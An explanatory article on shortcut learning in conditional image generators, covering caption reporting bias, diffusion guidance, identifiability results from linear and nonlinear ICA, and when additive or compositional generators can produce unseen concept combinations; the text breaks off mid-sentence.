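# Shortcut learning in generative models when conditions mix correlated concepts

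## Concepts, conditions and shortcuts

A conditional generative model is a program that produces data, usually images, to match a description called the condition, which may be a caption, a class label or a list of attributes. Shortcut learning happens when the model ties together two things that were merely correlated in its training data, so that a request for one also brings in the other. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which PixArt-α, a text-to-image model released in 2023, was given the prompt "yellow strawberry" and produced a red strawberry.

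Their explanation starts with the captions. Nearly all photographs of strawberries show red ones, and people who caption them rarely mention the colour. Unless the training data contain the words "red strawberry", or pictures of strawberries in other colours, little in them separates the colour from the fruit. Linguists use the term "reporting bias" for this habit of leaving out the obvious. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, trace it to ordinary rules of conversation, such as giving no more information than the listener needs, and they find it in machine-written captions as well as human ones. People mention a colour when it is unusual, as the counts in *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) show. In 2.33 billion English image captions from the web, the colour word that most often comes before "banana" is "green", and before both "cherry" and "swan" it is "black".

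Models still learn an object's usual colour from the pictures. For a list of nouns with a typical colour, the most frequent colour word in the captions was right only 55% of the time, while OpenCLIP, which was trained on such captions together with their images, was right 94% of the time. So a model can firmly connect bananas with yellow even though people rarely write that in captions.

The red strawberry error is not inevitable. Park and colleagues used it to motivate a small controlled experiment and did not trace it to PixArt-α's training captions. Kamath and colleagues regard colour as one of the easier cases and left it out of their study for that reason. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same black, so a model can combine a common colour with a common object even when the pairing is rare.

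The strawberry example also dates from 2024, so it does not show what a current model would draw. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested fourteen newer models on prompts that overturn a law of nature taught in middle school, which demands much more than a change of colour. Every model scored lower on these than on matching factual prompts, even when the prompt spelled out what the picture should show. The open model SANA 1.5 fell from 0.82 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best closed models, such as Nano Banana Pro, fell far less.

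### The set-up in symbols

Park and colleagues use two functions to relate concepts to images and conditions. A scene has a list of latent concepts z = (z₁, …, z_d), such as shape, colour and size. The data generator G turns these concepts into an image, x = G(z), and the mixing function M turns them into the condition, h = M(z). In the simplest case h = z, and the condition gives every concept exactly. More often M drops or blurs some of the concepts, which leaves the condition underspecified. For example, a red strawberry on a white plate becomes the caption "strawberry".

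Park and colleagues also assume that G is invertible and that the concepts vary independently, P(z) = P(z₁) · … · P(z_d). Independence makes it meaningful to change an object's colour without changing its shape. The assumption describes the full space of possible scenes, but a training set drawn from that space can violate it badly.

The model sees pairs of x and h and learns to sample from p(x | h), the distribution of images given the condition. It never sees z. Written out over the concepts, the target is

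p(x | h) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(z | h).

The second factor contains the correlations. If 99 of 100 training images captioned "strawberry" show red fruit, a perfect model should draw red fruit 99 times in 100 for that caption. Problems arise when a condition never occurred in training. For example, the training data may not define p(x | h) for "yellow strawberry", so the output depends on how the network generalizes from other captions.

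### How a conditional diffusion model works

Most of the controlled experiments on this question use diffusion models, which turn noise into images. In training, the program takes an image x, picks a noise level t at random and adds Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = a_t x + b_t ε, with a_t² + b_t² = 1.

At low levels x_t is almost the original image, and at the highest it is almost pure noise. A neural network ε_θ receives the noisy image, the noise level and the condition, and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the average squared error

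E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, h)‖²

over the training images and their conditions. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this at lower and lower levels until a clean picture remains.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, relate the predicted noise to probability. The noise approximates −b_t ∇ log p(x_t | h), with the gradient taken with respect to the noisy image. This gradient, called the score, points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises its log probability fastest, so each denoising step moves the image towards something more probable under the condition.

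Under the squared-error loss, the best prediction is an average over everything that the noisy image and the condition leave open, including concepts the caption omits. Suppose the caption is "triangle" and nine in ten training triangles are red. At high noise the image hardly shows a colour, so the best prediction weights red nine to one over other colours. Once some colour has emerged, the prediction follows the colour visible in x_t. The network therefore learns to supply a colour that the caption doesn't mention.

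Classifier-free guidance is the usual way to make the output follow the condition more closely. During training the program now and then replaces the condition with an empty marker, so that one network learns both a conditional and an unconditional prediction. During sampling it combines the two:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(x_t, t, h) − w ε_θ(x_t, t).

With w = 0 this is the plain conditional prediction. A larger w pushes the image further along the difference between the two predictions, roughly towards images from which the condition is easy to guess. Ho and Salimans found that increasing w improves image quality but reduces variety. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted the method.

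Guidance amplifies whatever the network has associated with the condition, including accidental associations, so it does not fix shortcuts. In Park and colleagues' small models, guidance became effective only after the network had learned to vary the concepts separately.

### Shortcuts and missing combinations

The word "shortcut" comes from work on classifiers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position.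 The network used position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are a property of the data, from shortcuts, which arise when a model relies on such correlations. A correlation is spurious when it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, so the same correlation can be spurious for one task and useful for another. For example, water behind a bird is a spurious cue when the task is to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, but a useful one when the task is to identify the habitat.

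In a conditional generator, the shortcut is in how the model maps the condition to the image. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, explicitly compare this to shortcuts in classifiers. Their prompt for a butterfly in a bee's hive often produced a butterfly on a flower. The word "butterfly" had come to determine the surroundings as well, overriding the rest of the prompt.

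The smallest case has two concepts with two values each. This is also the design that Park and colleagues use for shape and colour:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Circle** | in the training data | in the training data |
| **Triangle** | in the training data | **missing** |

The support of the training data is the set of combinations that occur in it, here three of the four. Blue triangle is an unseen combination because the data contain blue things and triangles, but no blue triangles. If the three combinations in the support are equally common, the correlation coefficient between being a triangle and being red is a moderate 0.5, even though every triangle in the data is red.

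A model trained with complete captions ("red circle", "blue circle", "red triangle") might learn either of two rules. One sets the colour by the colour word. The other does the same for circles but makes every triangle red. Both rules fit the training data perfectly and differ only on the prompt "blue triangle", so more images of the same three kinds would not help to choose between them.

A rare combination is a milder problem than a missing one. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) proposes giving rare pairs more weight in training, so that the model performs well when a user sets each condition independently. The weight for a label, given another attribute, is P(label) / P(label | attribute). If triangles make up half of all images but only 1% of the blue ones, each blue triangle counts 50 times.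 If there are no blue triangles, the denominator is zero, so the method assumes that every combination has some positive probability.

### Three causes of confusion

When a model draws a red triangle for the prompt "blue triangle", the cause may be the training images, their captions or the learner. These causes are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together and produce the same picture.

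When a combination is missing from the support, the problem lies in the images. Sometimes the imbalance exists in the world, as with strawberries, and sometimes it comes from how the images were collected. For example, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a hypothetical dataset in which only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. In both cases, the captions may be entirely correct, and the direct remedy is to add pictures of the missing combination.

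A condition can fail even when all four cells are full. For example, annotators might write "red circle" and "blue circle" but only "triangle" for triangles of either colour. The model can draw blue triangles because the training images include them, but no caption pairs the word "blue" with a triangle. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, distinguish two such defects. The condition can be coarse, giving "red" for an exact hue, or it can omit a factor altogether, which the model must then infer from the images alone. They add that diverse images can make up for some of this, so incomplete captions do more harm when the data also have gaps.

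Both gaps occur in the table above if the captions of the red triangles omit the word "red". The model can then no longer attribute the colour to the colour word and has to produce red from "triangle" alone. Nothing in training shows which word should determine the colour when someone writes "blue triangle". As Park and colleagues removed "red" from more of the captions, the triangles they requested in blue came out purple and eventually red.

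Different networks can learn different rules from the same data. Geirhos and colleagues note that their fully connected network used position to tell stars from moons, which a convolutional network could not have done because it looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is, meaning roughly how easily a network can extract it. A network can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. The paper's theory shows that this bias is inevitable for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, but not for a linear one. For generators, Park and colleagues propose a related quantity, the concept signal |∂G/∂z_i|, which measures how strongly the image changes when one concept changes. Swapping bright red for bright blue changes many pixel values by a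 lot, while a slight change of size alters few.

Results about classifiers do not automatically apply to generators. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a classifier may rely solely on any feature that separates the classes, whereas a generative model has to account for what the whole example looks like. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes this advantage its main claim for generative models used as classifiers. But the advantage concerns which features a model can ignore. An image generator cannot ignore colour, since it must produce every pixel, but it can still take the colour from the wrong word in the prompt.

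A generated strawberry may be red for several reasons: yellow strawberries are rare in photographs, captions leave out the usual colour, and red is a conspicuous feature. A single image is not enough to identify the cause. An experimenter has to change one factor and hold the others fixed, which is much easier with coloured shapes than with a billion captions from the web.

### Two meanings of "mixing"

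The term "mixing function" is easy to misunderstand. In independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering hidden sources from recordings, mixing turns the sources into the data. For example, when two people talk at once, each microphone records a blend of both voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. In the notation used here, that map is G, from concepts to images, and the classical question of identifiability is whether the data determine the concepts.

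Park and colleagues use "mixing" for M, the map from concepts to the condition. The confusion of concepts in conditional generators concerns this map. An image can show shape and colour clearly while its caption blends them or leaves one out. Leaving out colour is a simple case. Let s = 0 for a circle and s = 1 for a triangle, and let c = 1 for red and c = −1 for blue. Captions that never mention colour convey only s, a linear function of the concepts in which c has zero weight. Captions that mention colour for circles but not for triangles convey s and (1 − s)c. The product makes the mixing nonlinear, because whether a caption reveals the colour depends on the shape.

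## What linear and nonlinear mixing leave recoverable

Most of the mathematics of mixing concerns G, the map from concepts to data. A statistician tries to recover both G and the concepts z from many samples of the data x alone. The results apply only partly to captions, but they show which assumptions make concepts recoverable and why more data cannot replace those assumptions.

A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe a simple model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints "heads" if the number is zero or more and "tails" otherwise. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1 and σ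 = 2 as for μ = 2 and σ = 4. With enough tosses, one could estimate the ratio accurately, but no estimation method could recover μ and σ separately.

### Linear mixing

In the linear case x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix of weights. For the two voices and two microphones mentioned earlier, this means

x₁ = a₁₁z₁ + a₁₂z₂

x₂ = a₂₁z₁ + a₂₂z₂,

and the weights depend on how far each speaker is from each microphone. Anyone who knew the weights could solve the equations for the two voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) has to find the weights as well. Its main assumption is that the voices are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other.

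A natural first step is to remove the correlation between the recordings, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) describes ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order, meaning on variances and covariances. Two signals have two variances and one covariance, but A has four unknown entries. These three numbers leave a rotation angle undetermined, because signals that are uncorrelated and have equal variance stay that way under any rotation.

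Two coin flips show the problem. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so that the pair always lies on a corner of a square. Now rotate the square by 45 degrees:

x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new pair (x₁, x₂) is equally likely to be (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) or (0, −√2). One of the two values is always zero, so their product averages zero and they are uncorrelated. Each still has variance 1, so the rotated pair has the same variances and covariance as the original coins. But x₁ and x₂ are dependent, since whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the same four points, at a smaller scale, to distinguish uncorrelated variables from independent ones. The dependence shows up in a higher-order average, that of x₁²x₂², which is 0 here but would be 1 for independent variables with variance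 1.

ICA relies on such higher-order information. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. To undo the mixing, Hyvärinen and Oja therefore look for the weighted sums of the recordings that are furthest from Gaussian. One measure of this distance is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −2 for each original coin and −1 for each rotated signal. Rotations by smaller angles give values between −2 and −1, so the weighted sums furthest from Gaussian are the original coins.

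The search fails if more than one source is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussians with equal variance form a round cloud whose density, proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), depends only on the distance from the centre, so every rotation of the cloud looks the same. A single Gaussian source can still be recovered, because there is no second one to rotate it with. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) summarises Comon's theorem, by which the matrix can be determined if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Two harmless ambiguities remain, because the mixture does not reveal the order of the voices or whether a voice was twice as loud with half the weight.

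Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. Suppose a rotation turns independent sources into signals that are also independent. The logarithm of the joint density is then a sum of one-variable terms in both coordinate systems, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero in both. If the second derivatives of the one-variable terms differ at some point, linear algebra shows that the rotation can only reorder the sources or flip their signs. The argument fails when two of these second derivatives are constant, which means that two of the sources are Gaussian.

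### Nonlinear mixing

Changing a circle to a triangle changes which pixels are coloured, so an image is not a weighted sum of shape and colour. The mixing function G is therefore nonlinear, and for nonlinear G, independence is far too weak an assumption to make the concepts recoverable.

The French mathematician Georges Darmois found the basic counterexample in 1952. Take any two continuous variables, for instance people's height x₁ and weight x₂. Define a new variable as the proportion of people of the same height who weigh less:

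g(x₁, x₂) = P(weight < x₂ | height = x₁).

A person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height. Height and this percentile also preserve all the information, since they can be converted back into height and weight. ICA would therefore have to accept them as the two hidden sources. It would also have to accept weight paired with a height percentile, or any smooth blend of height and weight paired with a percentile built the same way. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* calls this result absurd, since any observed variable could count as a source.

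Requiring non-Gaussian sources does not help, because one can stretch each new variable to match the true source's distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than order and scale.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version for representation learning, where the aim is a disentangled code with one entry for each concept. They showed that for any independent continuous concepts z, there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z almost everywhere. A rotation does this for Gaussian concepts.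 One can do the same for uniform concepts by transforming each into a Gaussian, rotating, and transforming the results back into uniform variables.

If we replace a generative model's concepts z with ẑ = f(z) and its generator G with G(f⁻¹(ẑ)), it produces the same images with the same probabilities, but its "concepts" are now blends of the old ones. No method that uses only images can tell which version is right, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

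A theorem about every possible generator need not describe the generators of real images. The same commentary allows that a model may converge on the true concepts rather than on a blend if its inductive biases happen to suit the data. These biases are tendencies that come from the model's architecture, training method and form of loss. Park and colleagues make a stronger claim, arguing from the success of modern generators that these models do separate at least some concepts, despite the impossibility results. That is compatible with the theorem, but such a model would succeed partly because of its biases, and different biases could have led it to learn different concepts from the same data.

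Another way to make the concepts recoverable is to restrict G itself, but the restriction must be neither too weak nor too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that if the matrix of partial derivatives of G is orthogonal everywhere, G can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which rules out nonlinear mixing. They also list milder restrictions that work, such as requiring G to be piecewise linear or letting each concept affect only a limited set of the observed variables.

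### What an extra variable restores

Recovery becomes possible again when each sample comes with a second observation u, such as a time segment, a country or a class label, that shifts the distribution of the concepts. The concepts must be independent of each other given u, and their distributions must differ enough across values of u.

Height and weight show why data from several groups helps. A table of weight percentiles for each height, made in one country, gives a variable that is independent of height there. In a country where height and weight are related differently, the same table gives percentiles that depend on height. The table guarantees independence only for the population it was made from, while true sources must be independent in every group.

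Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this into a theorem for a broad class of generative models. In the simplest version there is no noise, and u changes one parameter λ_i(u) for each concept. The log density of the data is then

log p(x | u) = Σ_i [b_i(z_i) + λ_i(u) T_i(z_i)] + log |det J(x)| + a constant for each u.

Here b_i and T_i are fixed functions of a single concept, and J describes how the inverse of G stretches the space around x. The term with J is what makes nonlinear mixing so hard, because G is unknown. But G is the same for every u. Subtracting the equation for a reference value u₀ removes both J and b_i and leaves

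Σ_i [λ_i(u) − λ_i(u₀)] T_i(z_i) + a constant.

Each additional value of u adds one linear equation of this kind. With enough equations, any other model that fits the data must have concepts whose functions T_i are linear combinations of the true ones, so the nonlinear problem reduces to a linear one.

In general, the theorem requires nk + 1 suitably different values of u for n concepts with k changing parameters each, so two concepts whose means and variances both change require five values. Under some further conditions, the remaining linear blend also disappears, and the concepts are known up to their order and a rescaling of each, which may be nonlinear. If the concepts are Gaussian and only their means change, the blend remains and the earlier rotation problem returns.

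In a simulation with five sources and 40 values of u, the recovered sources had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three kinds of autoencoder that did not use u failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also constructed a case in which an earlier ICA method took a shortcut. That method is trained to predict which time segment a sample came from, and in their data a single observed variable was enough to identify the segment, so the method predicted well without separating the sources.

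These guarantees hold in the limit of infinite data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the original results do not specify how many samples are enough. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) had already studied this question for one family of methods.

A caption used as u often breaks the theorem's conditions. Among pictures captioned "fruit", strawberries are red and bananas are yellow, so shape and colour are still correlated once the caption is known. The theorem also assumes that concepts vary continuously, but in the small experiments an object's shape is either a circle or a triangle. Khemakhem and colleagues at first claimed the same guarantee for discrete observations, such as text, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

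### When the concepts themselves are correlated

For linear mixing, independence is more than one needs. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, found how far it can be relaxed. It is enough that no source changes the expected value of another:

E(z_i | z_j) = E(z_i) for every pair.

Two signals whose magnitudes rise and fall together can satisfy this condition, provided that the magnitude of one gives no information about the other's sign. If the condition fails in even one direction for one pair, the data in general no longer determine A.

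Because its condition is weaker, the theorem excludes some special sources that ordinary ICA can handle, such as the two coins. In the rotated pair, x₂ averages zero whatever value x₁ takes, so the rotated pair satisfies the condition just as the original coins do. The paper gives two simple tests that guarantee recovery, and the coins fail both because they are both symmetric and have the same kurtosis.

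More importantly for image generators, the condition still implies zero correlation. The condition fails in the training set of red circles, blue circles and red triangles. Half of the circles and all of the triangles are red, so knowing the shape changes the expected colour.

Correlation especially harms nonlinear models that assume independent concepts. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) shows that when the true concepts are correlated, any such model that matches the data distribution perfectly must be entangled. If each of the model's variables followed exactly one true concept, the variables would be correlated too, which contradicts the assumption that they are independent. Better fitting makes the entanglement worse, since a model can only match the data by blending the concepts.

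Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, drop the assumption that concepts are independent. They prove that discrete concepts can be recovered from unlabelled images even when the concepts are correlated, as a dog's eyes and fur are through its breed. The proof requires that the generator be invertible and that concepts affect sufficiently different parts of the image. The colour and shape of a single object hardly meet the second condition, since both affect the same pixels.

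The theorem also requires every combination of concept values to have positive probability, so concepts can be correlated as long as no combination is missing. If there are no blue triangles, for example, the three remaining kinds of image could be three values of a single concept, because nothing in the images shows that "red triangle" has two parts, one of which could change alone.

### From images to conditions

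Unlike ICA, a conditional generator has to learn which part of the condition controls which concept, and that depends on M rather than G.

As long as the condition depends on the concepts alone, the model's target is the sum introduced earlier,

p(x | h) = Σ_z p(x | z) p_train(z | h).

The training correlations enter through the second factor. By Bayes' rule, this factor is proportional to p(h | z) p_train(z), or how often such a scene receives this condition times how often the scene occurs in the training data.

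If every scene has its own condition, each h allows only one z, which has probability 1 whatever the training frequencies. Even if only one triangle in a thousand is blue, the correct response to "blue triangle" is always a blue triangle. When several scenes share a condition, the condition is lossy, and the training frequencies affect how probable each scene is. Suppose 90 of 100 training triangles are red and 10 are blue. If captions never mention colour, a perfect model draws red for "triangle" 90% of the time. If people leave out "red" half the time but "blue" only one time in ten, the bare caption "triangle" belongs to 45 red triangles and one blue one. The perfect model then draws red 98% of the time, because people's reporting habits have made the correlation stronger than it was in the pictures.

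In such a case the learner has correctly reproduced the training distribution, but a user who expected a varied set of triangles wanted a different distribution.

### Three ways to encode shape and colour

Take the training set of red circles, blue circles and red triangles again. Let s be 0 for a circle and 1 for a triangle, and let k be −1 for red and +1 for blue. Here are three possible conditions for the same pictures:

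| | Linear code (s + k, s − k) | One symbol for each combination | Words, with "red" sometimes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red circle** | (−1, 1) | A | "red circle" |
| **Blue circle** | (1, −1) | B | "blue circle" |
| **Red triangle** | (0, 2) | C | "red triangle" or "triangle" |
| **Blue triangle (unseen)** | (2, 0) | D | "blue triangle" |

The linear code blends shape and colour in both entries, but it is invertible. Half the difference between the entries gives the colour, and half their sum gives the shape. The code for a blue triangle equals the code for a blue circle plus that for a red triangle minus that for a red circle, all three of which are in the training set. A network whose output colour depends linearly on the code would therefore get the blue triangle right. But a network need not be linear, and ICA could not reliably separate shape from colour in this code because they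 are correlated in the training set.

Giving each combination its own symbol is also invertible, since D means only a blue triangle. This encoding is nonlinear because the indicator for D is the product of "is blue" and "is a triangle". A network usually stores a learned list of numbers for each symbol. No training image is labeled D, so training never adjusts that list to fit a picture, and the output for D is close to arbitrary. The condition keeps all the information but gives the network no way to build the new case from familiar parts. Numbered classes have the same problem when each class stands for a whole combination.

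In the last column, a randomly chosen fraction α of the captions for red triangles omit the word "red". This loses no information within the training set, because every triangle there is red and the caption "triangle" alone determines the colour. The omission does harm only when someone asks for a blue triangle, because it leaves fewer captions that link a triangle's colour to the colour word.

Whether a condition preserves the concepts, and whether it represents a new combination in terms that have a meaning in the training set, matter more than whether the mixing is linear. Linear mixing can still lose a concept, as when a condition always omits colour, and the separate symbols preserve every concept even though they are nonlinear. So nonlinearity is not the problem in Park and colleagues' incomplete conditions, although they attribute the correlation there to a "non-linear mixing function".

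### A worked example with a hidden colour word

The following calculation is an invented illustration. It replaces the image generator with a least-squares fit that predicts one number, the object's colour y, where −1 is red and +1 is blue. The condition gives the shape and a colour word q, which is −1 for "red", +1 for "blue" and 0 if the word is hidden. The training set has equal numbers of red circles, blue circles and red triangles.

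Suppose first that the effects of shape and colour word simply add up. The prediction is a₀ + βq for circles and a₁ + βq for triangles, with the same slope β for both. Because each shape has its own starting level, the slope depends only on how the colour changes with the word within each shape. Among circles the two always change together. Among triangles the word varies, with variance α(1 − α), but the colour never does. Balancing the two gives

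β = 2 / (2 + α(1 − α)).

The average triangle in the training set has colour −1 and word value −(1 − α). A request for a blue triangle has word value +1, which is 2 − α higher. The fit therefore answers

y = −1 + β(2 − α).

At α = 0, this colour value is +1, which is blue. It falls to 0.33 at α = 0.5 and to 0 at α = 1, which is purple, halfway between red and blue. The slope hardly changes and never falls below 0.88, but the fit explains the red triangles differently. With complete captions, it attributes their colour to the word "red". As the word disappears from more captions, the fit attributes more of the redness to the triangle itself, which counteracts the effect of the word "blue".

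If each shape has its own slope, the best slope for triangles is exactly zero whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1, because their captions include both q = −1 and q = 0 while their colour is always −1. The answer to "blue triangle" is then −1, a pure red. Hiding the colour word in one caption out of a thousand is enough for this result. At α = 0 or α = 1, the triangle captions have only one value of q, so the data don't determine the slope and any answer is consistent with them.

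When 0 < α < 1, the training data do not determine whether the answer is red or blue, because two rules that match every example disagree. The fit with separate slopes gives red. The other rule follows the colour word if there is one and draws a bare "triangle" red, which as a formula is y = q for circles and y = q² + q − 1 for triangles. It gives +1, blue, for every α. The additive fit does not match every example, and at α = 0.5 it has a mean squared error of 0.07.

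| Share of red triangles with "red" hidden (α) | Additive fit | Separate slopes | Follow the word if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | undetermined | 1 |
| **0.25** | 0.60 | −1 | 1 |
| **0.5** | 0.33 | −1 | 1 |
| **0.75** | 0.14 | −1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0.00 | undetermined | 1 |

*Predicted colour for "blue triangle", from −1 (red) to +1 (blue).*

The form of the rule, not the training data, determines the colour of a blue triangle at every α, even with complete captions. Each column of the table uses a rule with a different built-in preference. A single fully captioned blue triangle would change the separate-slopes fit's prediction. Without such an example, any guarantee requires assumptions about how the generator combines concepts.

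A diffusion network could learn many rules besides these three, and it generates a whole image rather than one average colour. The networks that Park and colleagues trained matched none of the columns exactly, because the additive fit stops at purple and their triangles went past it.

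## When a model can combine concepts it never saw together

No number of pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles determines what a blue triangle looks like. Guaranteeing that a model can generate unseen combinations requires a restriction on the generator G, because assumptions about how often concepts occur together are not enough. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen et al., 2024) illustrates this with an extreme case in which each value of each concept occurs in only one combination. The training scenes then lie along a curve, while the possible combinations fill a space with many dimensions. Knowing G on the curve reveals nothing about G elsewhere unless G has a restricted form.

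### Additive generators

The simplest restriction is that each concept makes its own contribution to the image and the contributions add up:

G(z₁, z₂) = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂).

Three combinations then determine the fourth, since the separate contributions cancel in

G(triangle, blue) = G(triangle, red) + G(circle, blue) − G(circle, red).

Whether shape and colour combine additively depends on how the image shows them. An invented example with two-pixel images illustrates this. In one version, the left pixel encodes colour (−1 for red, +1 for blue) and the right pixel encodes shape (0 for a circle, 1 for a triangle). In the other version, the two pixels together show a single coloured object on a black background. A circle covers only the left pixel and a triangle covers both. Covered pixels take the object's colour value, and the rest are 0.

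| | Swatch and lamp | One coloured object |
|---|---|---|
| **Red circle** | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| **Blue circle** | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **Red triangle** | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| **Blue triangle, by the additive rule** | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| **Blue triangle, true image** | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The additive rule draws the swatch and lamp correctly, but it draws the coloured object as a blue triangle with a red corner. The right pixel of that object is the product s·k, where s is 0 for a circle and 1 for a triangle, and k is the colour. Shape and colour interact because the colour shows only when the object is a triangle.

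A more flexible model does not solve the problem. Suppose it computes the right pixel with the formula as + bk + dsk + e. The two circles force b and e to be zero, and the red triangle forces a − d = −1. All three images fit both a = −1, d = 0, which gives the blue triangle a red corner, and a = 0, d = 1, which gives it a blue corner.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that additivity helps even when the training images have no concept labels. They studied an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. If the true generator and the decoder are both additive and the decoder rebuilds every training image perfectly, then under some further conditions each part of the decoder matches one part of the true generator,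 apart from constants that cancel in the sum. Each part was trained on every value of its own concept that appears in the training data, so the decoder also draws the right image for new pairs of those values. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation because the set of all such pairs is a Cartesian product.

The theorem allows the concepts to be correlated, which ICA does not. Its other conditions mostly concern smoothness. The contributions must be sufficiently curved, since a linear generator would bring back undetectable blends. The training scenes must also form one connected region. Otherwise, an entry of the code could follow one concept in one part of the data and another concept elsewhere. The theorem does not cover concepts with only a few separate values, such as circle and triangle.

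In one experiment, two balls moved up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half. An additive decoder and an unrestricted one both reconstructed the training images with very small errors, but only the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half. On the unseen images, the additive decoder's code had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the true heights, compared with 0.74 for the unrestricted decoder.

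Lachapelle and colleagues stress that a decoder can separate the concepts perfectly on the training scenes and still produce arbitrary images outside them. Additivity prevents this, but an additive decoder can't draw one ball passing in front of another, because the front ball hides the one behind it instead of adding to it.

### A known way of combining parts

Occlusion is manageable if the learner knows how the parts fit together. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, study generators of the form

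G(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each φ_k draws one part on its own canvas, and the composition function C combines the canvases, for instance by laying one over another. The learner is given C and the true concept values for every image, so it has to learn only the φ_k.

By the chain rule,

∂G/∂z_k = (∂C/∂φ_k) · (∂φ_k/∂z_k).

The training data give the left side, and C is known, so one can solve for how φ_k changes with z_k wherever the part is visible. If one image hides half of the rear object, other images with the same rear object and a different front object can reveal the rest. Wiedemer and colleagues call the support sufficient if, for every value of every concept, the training scenes together reveal the whole part. If every value needed later also occurs in training, one can add up the changes from a known starting point and recover φ_k completely. A model that has C built in and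 fits the training scenes perfectly must then be correct on all combinations.

Wiedemer and colleagues used images of two small shapes, each with its own position, shape, size and colour. In training, one of the two always kept a standard configuration while the other varied. An ordinary network explained 95% of the variance in new images of this kind (R² = 0.95), but its R² on the full range of combinations was −0.50, which is worse than always predicting the average image. A network with C built in scored 0.96 on the first test and 0.95 on the second. When some positions were removed from training altogether, this network failed at exactly those positions. When the two shapes always overlapped heavily in training, so that part of the rear one never showed, its R² on the full range of combinations fell to 0.59.

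The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A version with transparent pixels still reached 0.98, even though no possible training set could meet the requirement of sufficient support.

This approach also handles the coloured object with two pixels. Suppose C multiplies a colour by a mask that is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. The red triangle gives the triangle's mask, (1, 1), and the blue circle gives the value of blue, +1. Their product is the correct blue triangle. So a model can extrapolate even when shape and colour interact, if it has the right interaction built in.

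### Interactions of limited complexity

Brady and colleagues consider the case where the interaction is unknown but simple. They grade interactions by order. Concepts that affect different pixels have no interaction, and concepts whose effects add up in the same pixel have an interaction of at most first order. At second order, one concept can change the effect of another, but only at a constant rate. For two concepts that are single numbers, this gives

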